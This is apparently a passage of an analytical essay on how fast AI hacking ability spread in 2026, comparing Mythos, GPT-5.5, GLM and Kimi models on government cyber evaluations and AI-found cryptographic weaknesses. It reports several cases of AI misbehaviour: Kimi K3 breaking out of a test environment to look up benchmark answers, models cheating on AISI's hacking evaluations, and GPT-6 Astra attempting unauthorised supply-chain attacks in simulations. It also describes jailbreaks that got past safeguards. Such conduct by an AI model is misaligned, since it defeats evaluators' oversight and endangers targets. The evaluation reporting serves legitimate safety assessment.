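A jump in finding flaws is harder to measure. A benchmark can list the known flaws in a program and count how many a model finds, but *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that a model then gets no credit for finding a different, equally real flaw. Epoch AI found no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to be useful. The closest substitute was a private Anthropic test in which models had to find flaws and make the program crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 61.5%, a lead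 of about 15 percentage points, which is much smaller than its lead in completed exploits.

Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla, using the public catalogue in which companies and researchers record them. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The rise continued over the summer. In a later count, Epoch AI put the monthly total at around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement had been roughly 490.

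Higher spending could account for much of this increase. If a company spends $10,000 a month on searching its code and finds ten serious flaws, spending $40,000 on the same tool might find thirty rather than forty, because the easiest flaws are found first. The public catalogue would show a rise of 200%, although the tool had not improved. Glasswing partners had free credits from Anthropic, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Alarming news about Mythos had also just given companies a new reason to look for flaws.

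The partners' own accounts don't distinguish between the two explanations. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was using OpenAI's models as well as Mythos. Mozilla rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Both companies had received free credits, so Epoch AI did not treat them as neutral.

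Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, found a better comparison. He compared the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology companies that Anthropic's rules barred from using its models. The companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed relative to the Chinese companies, an increase of about 36 per company per month. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150%.

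This makes it unlikely that the whole rise came from something that affected every company equally, such as general improvements in AI. Spending could still explain the rise, because the companies with Mythos also had the credits and had publicly committed to using them. Anthropic had also chosen these companies for their importance, and Chinese companies disclose flaws under different rules. Mosk's result is good evidence that Glasswing as a whole worked, but it cannot show how many of the same flaws an older model would have found with the same money.

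Mythos may have helped most with checking suspected flaws. A model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves experts from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws mattered. This partly answers Schneier and Lie's complaint about the missing error rate.

### "Not a special model"

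Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits, so the charge of hype is wrong about that skill. The sceptics have a reasonable case about finding flaws. They argue that earlier models were already very good at it and that Anthropic's publicity made the change look more sudden than it was. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion and judged that the capabilities were not just "hype".

Much of the sceptical case is compatible with Clark's own remark that Mythos was "not a special model". Fort and Schneier also denied that it was unique. If cheap models inside a good system could already find serious flaws in April, Clark's warning came late for finding flaws. His forecast of "a few months" applied mainly to exploits, where Mythos had a real lead.

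Fort and Clark disagree more about what Anthropic should have done. Fort worried that describing the ability as exclusive would discourage organisations from using the tools they already had. Clark supported the restricted release, but the head start it gave defenders was more useful against exploits than against vulnerability searches, which attackers could already run with public models.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, accepted that the new ability was real but doubted that it would change much. In *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, Albergotti (2026) compared it to giving bicycle thieves better lock cutters in a city where many bikes have no lock at all. Thieves would steal a few more bikes, but they already had plenty to choose from. The comparison works for companies with weak passwords or old software, which attackers could break into without Mythos. It works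 less well for a flaw in a browser or an operating system, because millions of people use the same software and one exploit may work against all of them.

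## Did other companies build equally capable models within months?

OpenAI came close within weeks. On 30 April 2026, seventeen days after Clark's speech, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview, though Mythos was still better at building exploits. There is less evidence about other companies.

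OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cybersecurity model, to a restricted group within days of the speech. Training a large model takes longer than that, and Axios had reported when Anthropic announced Mythos that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. So Clark was partly describing work that a competitor had already begun.

The ordinary GPT-5.4 succeeded on 52.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, well below Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Cyber version would have needed a large boost from specialised training to catch up. GPT-5.5 is the better test of Clark's forecast because it is a general model, and he had argued that such models would develop hacking skill without special effort. AISI drew the same conclusion from its results.

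### GPT-5.5 against Mythos Preview

AISI tested the models on 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The advanced tasks, which it built with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, include writing exploits, attacking cryptography and working out what disguised malware does. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in AISI's tests earlier in April, perhaps on a different mix of tasks, so only scores from the same round make a fair comparison.

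The gap of 2.8 percentage points is within the margin of error. Each score comes from a limited number of tasks and attempts, so a different set of equally hard tasks could easily have reversed the order. "Similar" therefore means AISI could not tell which model was better. Both clearly outscored the next best model, GPT-5.4, by at least 16 points.

The results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, are even less precise. GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. If two models each had exactly a 25% chance of finishing, they would still score differently in about four out of five comparisons of ten attempts each. The average number of completed steps is more informative because it also counts the unfinished attempts, and both models averaged around 22. GPT-5.5 also failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, and got stuck in the same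 part of the network as Mythos.

In May, AISI reported that the newer Mythos checkpoint had broken the tie, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts against three of ten for GPT-5.5. That difference could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of a gap, because only the new checkpoint had finished it.

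Mythos also kept its clear lead on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos at carrying out attacks on weakly defended networks but not yet at building exploits, so it only partly fit Clark's description of "other systems just like this".

GPT-5.5's wider availability made up for some of that gap. Anyone could use it through ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming interface, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block malicious requests, but in six hours AISI developed a universal jailbreak, a way past those safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

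The jailbreak weakens The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped its extra caution. The public release of a similar model does not show that releasing it was safe, particularly if a skilled team can get past the model's safeguards in an afternoon.

### How AISI measures the pace

Clark's "few months" is easier to judge against the usual speed of progress. AISI measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take an expert.

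AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It runs each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over the years. AISI then uses the model's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

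AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, the curve gives a horizon of *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for progress since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months.

Starting from 16 minutes, a time horizon that doubles every 8 months reaches about 45 minutes after a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months reaches just over an hour and a half. At the faster rate, a company whose best model had half the leader's time horizon would reach the leader's current level in less than five months. Clark's forecast for rivals was therefore close to what AISI's trend would imply for such a company.

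The estimate does not depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But both groups fit their curves to only a few models, and AISI warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a law.

AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 had the longer horizon, because both models failed too rarely. To find the point where a model succeeds 80% of the time, AISI needs tasks that the model often fails, but its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Mythos never failed on the six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

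Because of the token limit on the shorter tasks, the results also understate what recent models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, forty times that limit. Without the limit, success rates on the shorter tasks were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons.

A model can also earn a score that overstates its skill by getting the right answer without solving the intended problem. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. This is another reason not to read much into a gap of a few points between two models.

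### Stronger models, June to December

Anthropic improved its model before OpenAI had fully caught up. In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was its most capable model yet at hacking. On tests of skills such as building exploits, it scored far above Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's best model for general use, but only modestly above Mythos Preview.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but added filters that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 at hacking. Anyone who got past the filters could use skills at the level of Mythos 5, though Anthropic said that breaking them was extremely difficult, but not impossible.

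On 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, "critical" was the higher of two danger levels. A model could reach it by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. That description covers both skills that had worried Anthropic about Mythos.

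The threshold is OpenAI's own judgement, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A "critical" rating advertises a powerful model, but it also invites regulation and had already led OpenAI to hold back part of a product, so OpenAI also had reasons not to exaggerate. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software or a supplier it trusts. The result measures how often the model misbehaves, not how skilled it is, so it does not confirm OpenAI's rating.

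GPT-5.5's test results and Astra's rating together make it likely that OpenAI had matched the April version of Mythos before the end of October, as Clark predicted. But he spoke of "other companies", and these results come from only one. He would be fully right about Western rivals only if another company, such as Google, had also reached that level by then, and AISI's comparison of GPT-5.5 with Mythos cannot show whether one had. If Anthropic's September claim about a Chinese open-weight model is correct, that model's developer would be the second to match Mythos.

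By December, the best models could also do more than attack weakly defended networks. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Designers of such ranges usually plant flaws so that there is always a way in, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own.

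One model broke into the hardened network on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. Success in a hardened simulation removes one of the main reasons for discounting the earlier results, though it does not prove that a model could defeat a real company's security staff. The NCSC told organisations that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

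### Weaknesses in encryption

The last major finding of the period was about mathematics rather than software. *Cryptography* uses mathematical methods to keep data private and to prove who sent it. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it protects bank logins, private chats and Wi-Fi networks. A programmer can patch a mistake in a program that encrypts data, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, even if the code is perfect, so the method has to be replaced everywhere.

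Mythos Preview had already produced results of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks researchers had found with it. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared secret key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full version's safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use.

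On 30 November, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had also found a theoretical attack on *post-quantum* standards, the newer methods meant to replace those that a future quantum computer could break. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), assessed the research and said it remained confident in the standards.

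Two days later, the US government separately disclosed that AI companies had told it about discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use". The disclosure came in a joint statement from the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

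The two messages are compatible, though they confused many people, because a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. Suppose an attacker has to try 2^128 possible keys and a new attack makes the search a thousand times faster. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would still need about ten billion years. Cryptographers would still want to replace the encryption, because researchers often improve on a first attack and replacing encryption across a large organisation takes years. An opponent can also record encrypted messages today and read them once a better attack exists.

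Part of the NSA's urgency predated the discoveries. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency already had a 1 January deadline in its programme for moving national security systems to newer methods. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

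On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's announcement that Monday (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said people should not worry about their bank accounts. He refused to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

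On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Their researchers made the discoveries independently during tests of unreleased models. The weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves, because they come from the mathematics and not from a programming mistake. The companies said that they had promptly told the US government, that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

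They did not disclose the names of the algorithms, their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries or how much computing power an attack would take, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are or whether the two companies found the same ones. The British confirmation makes it hard to dismiss the discovery as publicity, but it rests on information the NCSC received from the US government and includes no public proof.

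The companies' plans suggest that they take the problem seriously. Both had planned to switch to post-quantum methods several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies may expect faster progress in AI than the NCSC does, or they may find it easier to change their systems than a hospital or a power company would. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and many people will get it through automatic updates.

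The separate discoveries fit Clark's claim that such abilities would not stay with one company. They are weaker evidence about hacking, because finding a flaw in mathematics is a different skill from building an exploit. The companies also did not say how much their researchers contributed.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticised the secrecy. He argued that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST rather than the NSA should explain the problem to the public. An organisation that does not know which methods are weak cannot decide which systems to replace first. But naming a weak method would also tell attackers where to look before most of its users could replace it.

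In a 7 December update, Soghoian cited a Reuters report that the NSA had made the AI companies shut down their cryptography research and had proposed rules for future work. He said telling the companies to stop was unwise and would not work. In their joint statement, the companies had cited a similar argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

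## Have Chinese open-weight models caught up?

By the end of August 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with hacking scores close to those of Mythos Preview. Clark had expected such a model in April 2027 at the earliest. GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI. It scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview at finding known flaws and lower at building exploits, though Z.ai ran those tests itself. As recently as July, British and American government testers had found the best Chinese models well behind.

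### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor the model, withdraw it, or correct its safeguards once someone finds a way past them. After AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards in April, OpenAI could change them for every user at once. If GPT-5.5 had been open-weight, people who already had a copy could have kept the old version. AISI therefore calls the risk from releasing a dangerous open model "persistent and irreversible".

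*Refusal training*, in which the developer teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is one safeguard that remains when the weights are released. AISI says anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily, but its testers rarely needed to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, occasionally refused a task but usually complied after a few more attempts.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, found a similar weakness in an earlier Z.ai model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But when testers asked it to build exploits without stating a criminal purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks.

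This permissiveness can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the leading American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

### A gap of four to seven months

In July, AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. It matched each open model with a closed one that had scored about the same, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open model AISI had tested, and it trailed by 4 to 7 months. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

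The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a web application or breaking encryption. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. The comparison is least reliable at expert level, the hardest, which had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

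The open models did worse on cyber ranges, where they had to carry out a long attack. On a range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best models on this range.

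AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also could not tell why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. A developer could fix the second problem with general training in long tasks, without teaching the model anything about hacking.

The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 range attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but are of little use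 if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tuned its software for them. It also warned against projecting the gap forward. The closed models that matched GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were all older than Mythos Preview, so the study could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

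Clark (2026) discussed the study that month in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, and wrote that the gap was shrinking between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier". He thought the weaker range results fitted a pattern in which open models look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones, a quality the industry calls "big model smell". He did not revise or mention his April forecast. He expected the gap to define the next few years, because most AI policy assumes that a few companies control the strongest models and that governments can act through those companies.

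### Did GLM-5.2 match Mythos in June?

Some press reports had already said the gap had closed. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) cites a 26 June Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios) reported that the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models.

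Semgrep's test covered one common type of flaw, in which a web application hands over a record without checking whether the user is allowed to see it. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, against 37% and 28% for two set-ups of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports. The score, called F1, combines *precision* (*P*), the share of a model's reports that are correct, with *recall* (*R*), the share of the real flaws that it finds:

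F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model would score 40% if half of its reports were right and it found a third of the flaws. GLM-5.2 was therefore competitive at a task none of these models did well. Semgrep's own software, which guides a model through the search, scored 53% to 61%.

GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the 59 security challenges Graphistry set, the most of any open model and as many as some closed ones. Claude Opus solved 35 when Graphistry ran it inside its own software. eWeek concluded that the two tests showed that GLM-5.2 is good at assisted security analysis, but not that it equals Mythos at building exploits.

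CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview through the same tests, which makes for a much better comparison. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. Both gaps are far larger than the margins of error.

CAISI also placed the models on a single scale with a method that examiners use to compare students and questions. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and chooses the values that best fit the results, assuming that

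probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale, as it had on AISI's narrow tasks. On this scale, a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would have about a 91% chance at the same task.

The June reports and the official tests are compatible because Mythos Preview's clearest advance over Opus 4.6 was in building exploits rather than finding flaws. A model at the level of Opus 4.6 could therefore come close to Mythos in a test of finding flaws and still be far behind in one of exploiting them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a related pattern in GLM-5.2, which did best on self-contained technical tasks and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended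 research into real software.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, also based in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Clark wrote a few days later that K3 typically matched or trailed the best closed models on standard tests, but he noticed some brittleness. He suspected "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model to do well on popular tests in a way that weakens its wider abilities.

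Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports Clark's suspicion as far as hacking is concerned. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target program on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

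On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access. The best American models finished in six or seven of ten. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

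The leading American models had improved since April, so their lead over Kimi K3 is larger than the gap that matters for Clark's forecast. AISI reported in the spring that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, five more than Kimi K3. Opus 4.6 averaged 16, just below Kimi K3. Opus 4.6 was about five months older than Kimi K3, so this result also fits AISI's range of 4 to 7 months.

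Some users objected that the test was unfair to Kimi K3, which generates an unusually large amount of text. The 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones may therefore have stopped it while it was still making progress. The objection is plausible for that test, but it does not explain the exploit results well. When CAISI ran ExploitBench with GLM-5.2, it limited each task to 300 messages, not to a number of tokens. If the institutes kept that rule for Kimi K3, long messages would not have counted against it.

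The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model before publishing the weights, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot has since released the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

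### Distillation as an explanation

Kimi K3 is oddly weak at hacking for a model that came close to the best on general tests. The Decoder suggests that *distillation* may be the reason. A developer distils another model by training its own on that model's answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

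Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests to its public models. Anyone who collected Fable's answers in bulk would get plenty of good material on programming and general knowledge but few examples of how to build an exploit. A model trained on those answers would be strong in general but weak at building exploits, as Kimi K3 was.

The Decoder sees support for this in the official results, because the American models showed their full hacking ability only with their safeguards switched off. That confirms that answers about hacking were hard to obtain, but not that Moonshot trained on the American models' other answers. Benchmaxxing would produce a similar pattern, and so would training a model little on security tasks. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

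Even if distillation explains the gap in July, it did not hold Chinese companies back for long. Within weeks Z.ai had more than doubled its score on ExploitBench, and Moonshot made a similar gain in October. If blocked answers were the main obstacle, both companies found another way to teach their models the skill.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. It said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it needed more safety testing first. Meanwhile, selected security companies could use it in controlled conditions. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

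GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. All its gains came from further training, in which it attempted tasks in simulated workspaces and received rewards for succeeding. Some tasks rewarded finding security flaws, a skill Z.ai intended to improve. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the largest gains were in exploiting flaws, which Z.ai had not planned. In the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that its hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Anthropic had also found that exploit-building emerged without explicit training, though Z.ai's training was closer to that skill than Anthropic's.

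Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just above Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can trigger known flaws. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far above GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below Mythos 5 at 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5%. Z.ai also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, including some in the Linux kernel, and had rated over 1,000 of them high or critical.

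GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a safety review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service. That condition will not stop a criminal group. Hardware might be more of an obstacle, since the model takes up at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The group could run it on a rented server, though not on an ordinary laptop.

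The two-week delay gave Z.ai's partners time to test the model but gave everyone else very little time. Z.ai had said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights.

The training turned out to be weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that in tests for Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so an outside comparison would be more convincing. But the result is not surprising, because CAISI had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, and AISI had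 found one in other open models.

### Moonshot removes some of the training data

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Before the release, it tried to reduce the model's hacking ability by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training, so that the model would not extend what freely available systems could do.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained on all the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still did far better than Kimi K3, which solved only 33.3%.

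Removing material from the training data has an advantage over refusal training, because an attacker who strips out a model's refusals can use everything it learned but has to supply anything it didn't. But K3.1 Pro had evidently learned most of the necessary skills from other data, probably ordinary programming. A capable attacker could also train a downloaded copy on the missing material.

Other companies' releases limit the benefit too. An attacker who found K3.1 Pro too weak could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% when Moonshot ran the same test on it. A company that weakens its model therefore makes it somewhat less useful but does little for public safety unless its competitors do the same.

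These percentages are hard to compare with Mythos Preview's performance because Moonshot designed and ran the test itself and published no score for the April version of Mythos. Moonshot did say that K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models. High scores from this family of models also call for some caution, because in August Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

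### Was Clark's forecast too slow?

If AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model should match the April 2026 Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The older gap of 6 to 10 months gives October 2026 to February 2027. Both ranges end before April 2027, when Clark's forecast window opens on the earlier reading of his words.

The calculation assumes that open models can follow a sudden jump as quickly as ordinary progress, but AISI said its study could not show this. Epoch AI estimated that, on the earlier trend, a model like Mythos Preview was not due until November 2026. If open models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they would have reached Mythos's level between March and June 2027. Clark's figure was therefore reasonable if he thought Mythos was an unusual leap and Chinese companies would make only steady progress.

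The measured results are closer to the faster forecast:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.1% | 77.2% | – | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 21.4–24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 157 exploits | 29 exploits | – | 105 exploits |
| The Last Ones, average steps | 22 of 32 | 11 | 17 | – |

AISI or CAISI ran The Last Ones and the ExploitBench tests of the first three models. Z.ai reported all of GLM-5.3's scores, and GLM-5.2's scores on CyberGym and ExploitGym. On the tests the institutes ran, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were clearly behind Mythos Preview.

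GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. Its lead over Mythos Preview on CyberGym is too small to be meaningful because different people ran the tests, but it had at least matched Mythos Preview at triggering known flaws. On ExploitBench it scored 2.8 points lower. Z.ai's table gives GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the same scores as the joint government test, which suggests that Z.ai's figures are on a similar scale. But ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without completing any exploits. GLM-5.3 could therefore be close to Mythos Preview in points but further behind in completed exploits.

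The gap is wider on ExploitGym, which counts only finished exploits. In two hours, GLM-5.3 built two-thirds as many as Mythos Preview. In six hours it built 130, still fewer than Mythos Preview built in two. Z.ai's version of the test may have produced slightly high scores, because GLM-5.2 built 29 exploits on it, while Opus 4.6, which AISI and CAISI considered about equally capable, had built 15.

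By these figures, no open model had matched Mythos Preview at both skills by the end of August. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, Fasano and colleagues report. That confirms its rank among open models but doesn't show that it equals Mythos. K3.1 Pro may have closed the remaining gap in October, since its exploit score was well over twice Kimi K3's, but only on Moonshot's own test.

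Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as their example because it could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger of a cheaper competitor with weak safeguards. But the statement also implies that the head start Anthropic gave defenders through Glasswing lasted less than half a year, and that Clark, its co-founder, overestimated how long the Chinese models would take by at least seven months.

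Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, made a more accurate prediction. Axios reported in June that he had publicly predicted the company would probably have an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year. Within two months, GLM-5.3 came near Fable's level on general tests, though not at building exploits.

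## Have attackers used AI to break into real websites and systems?

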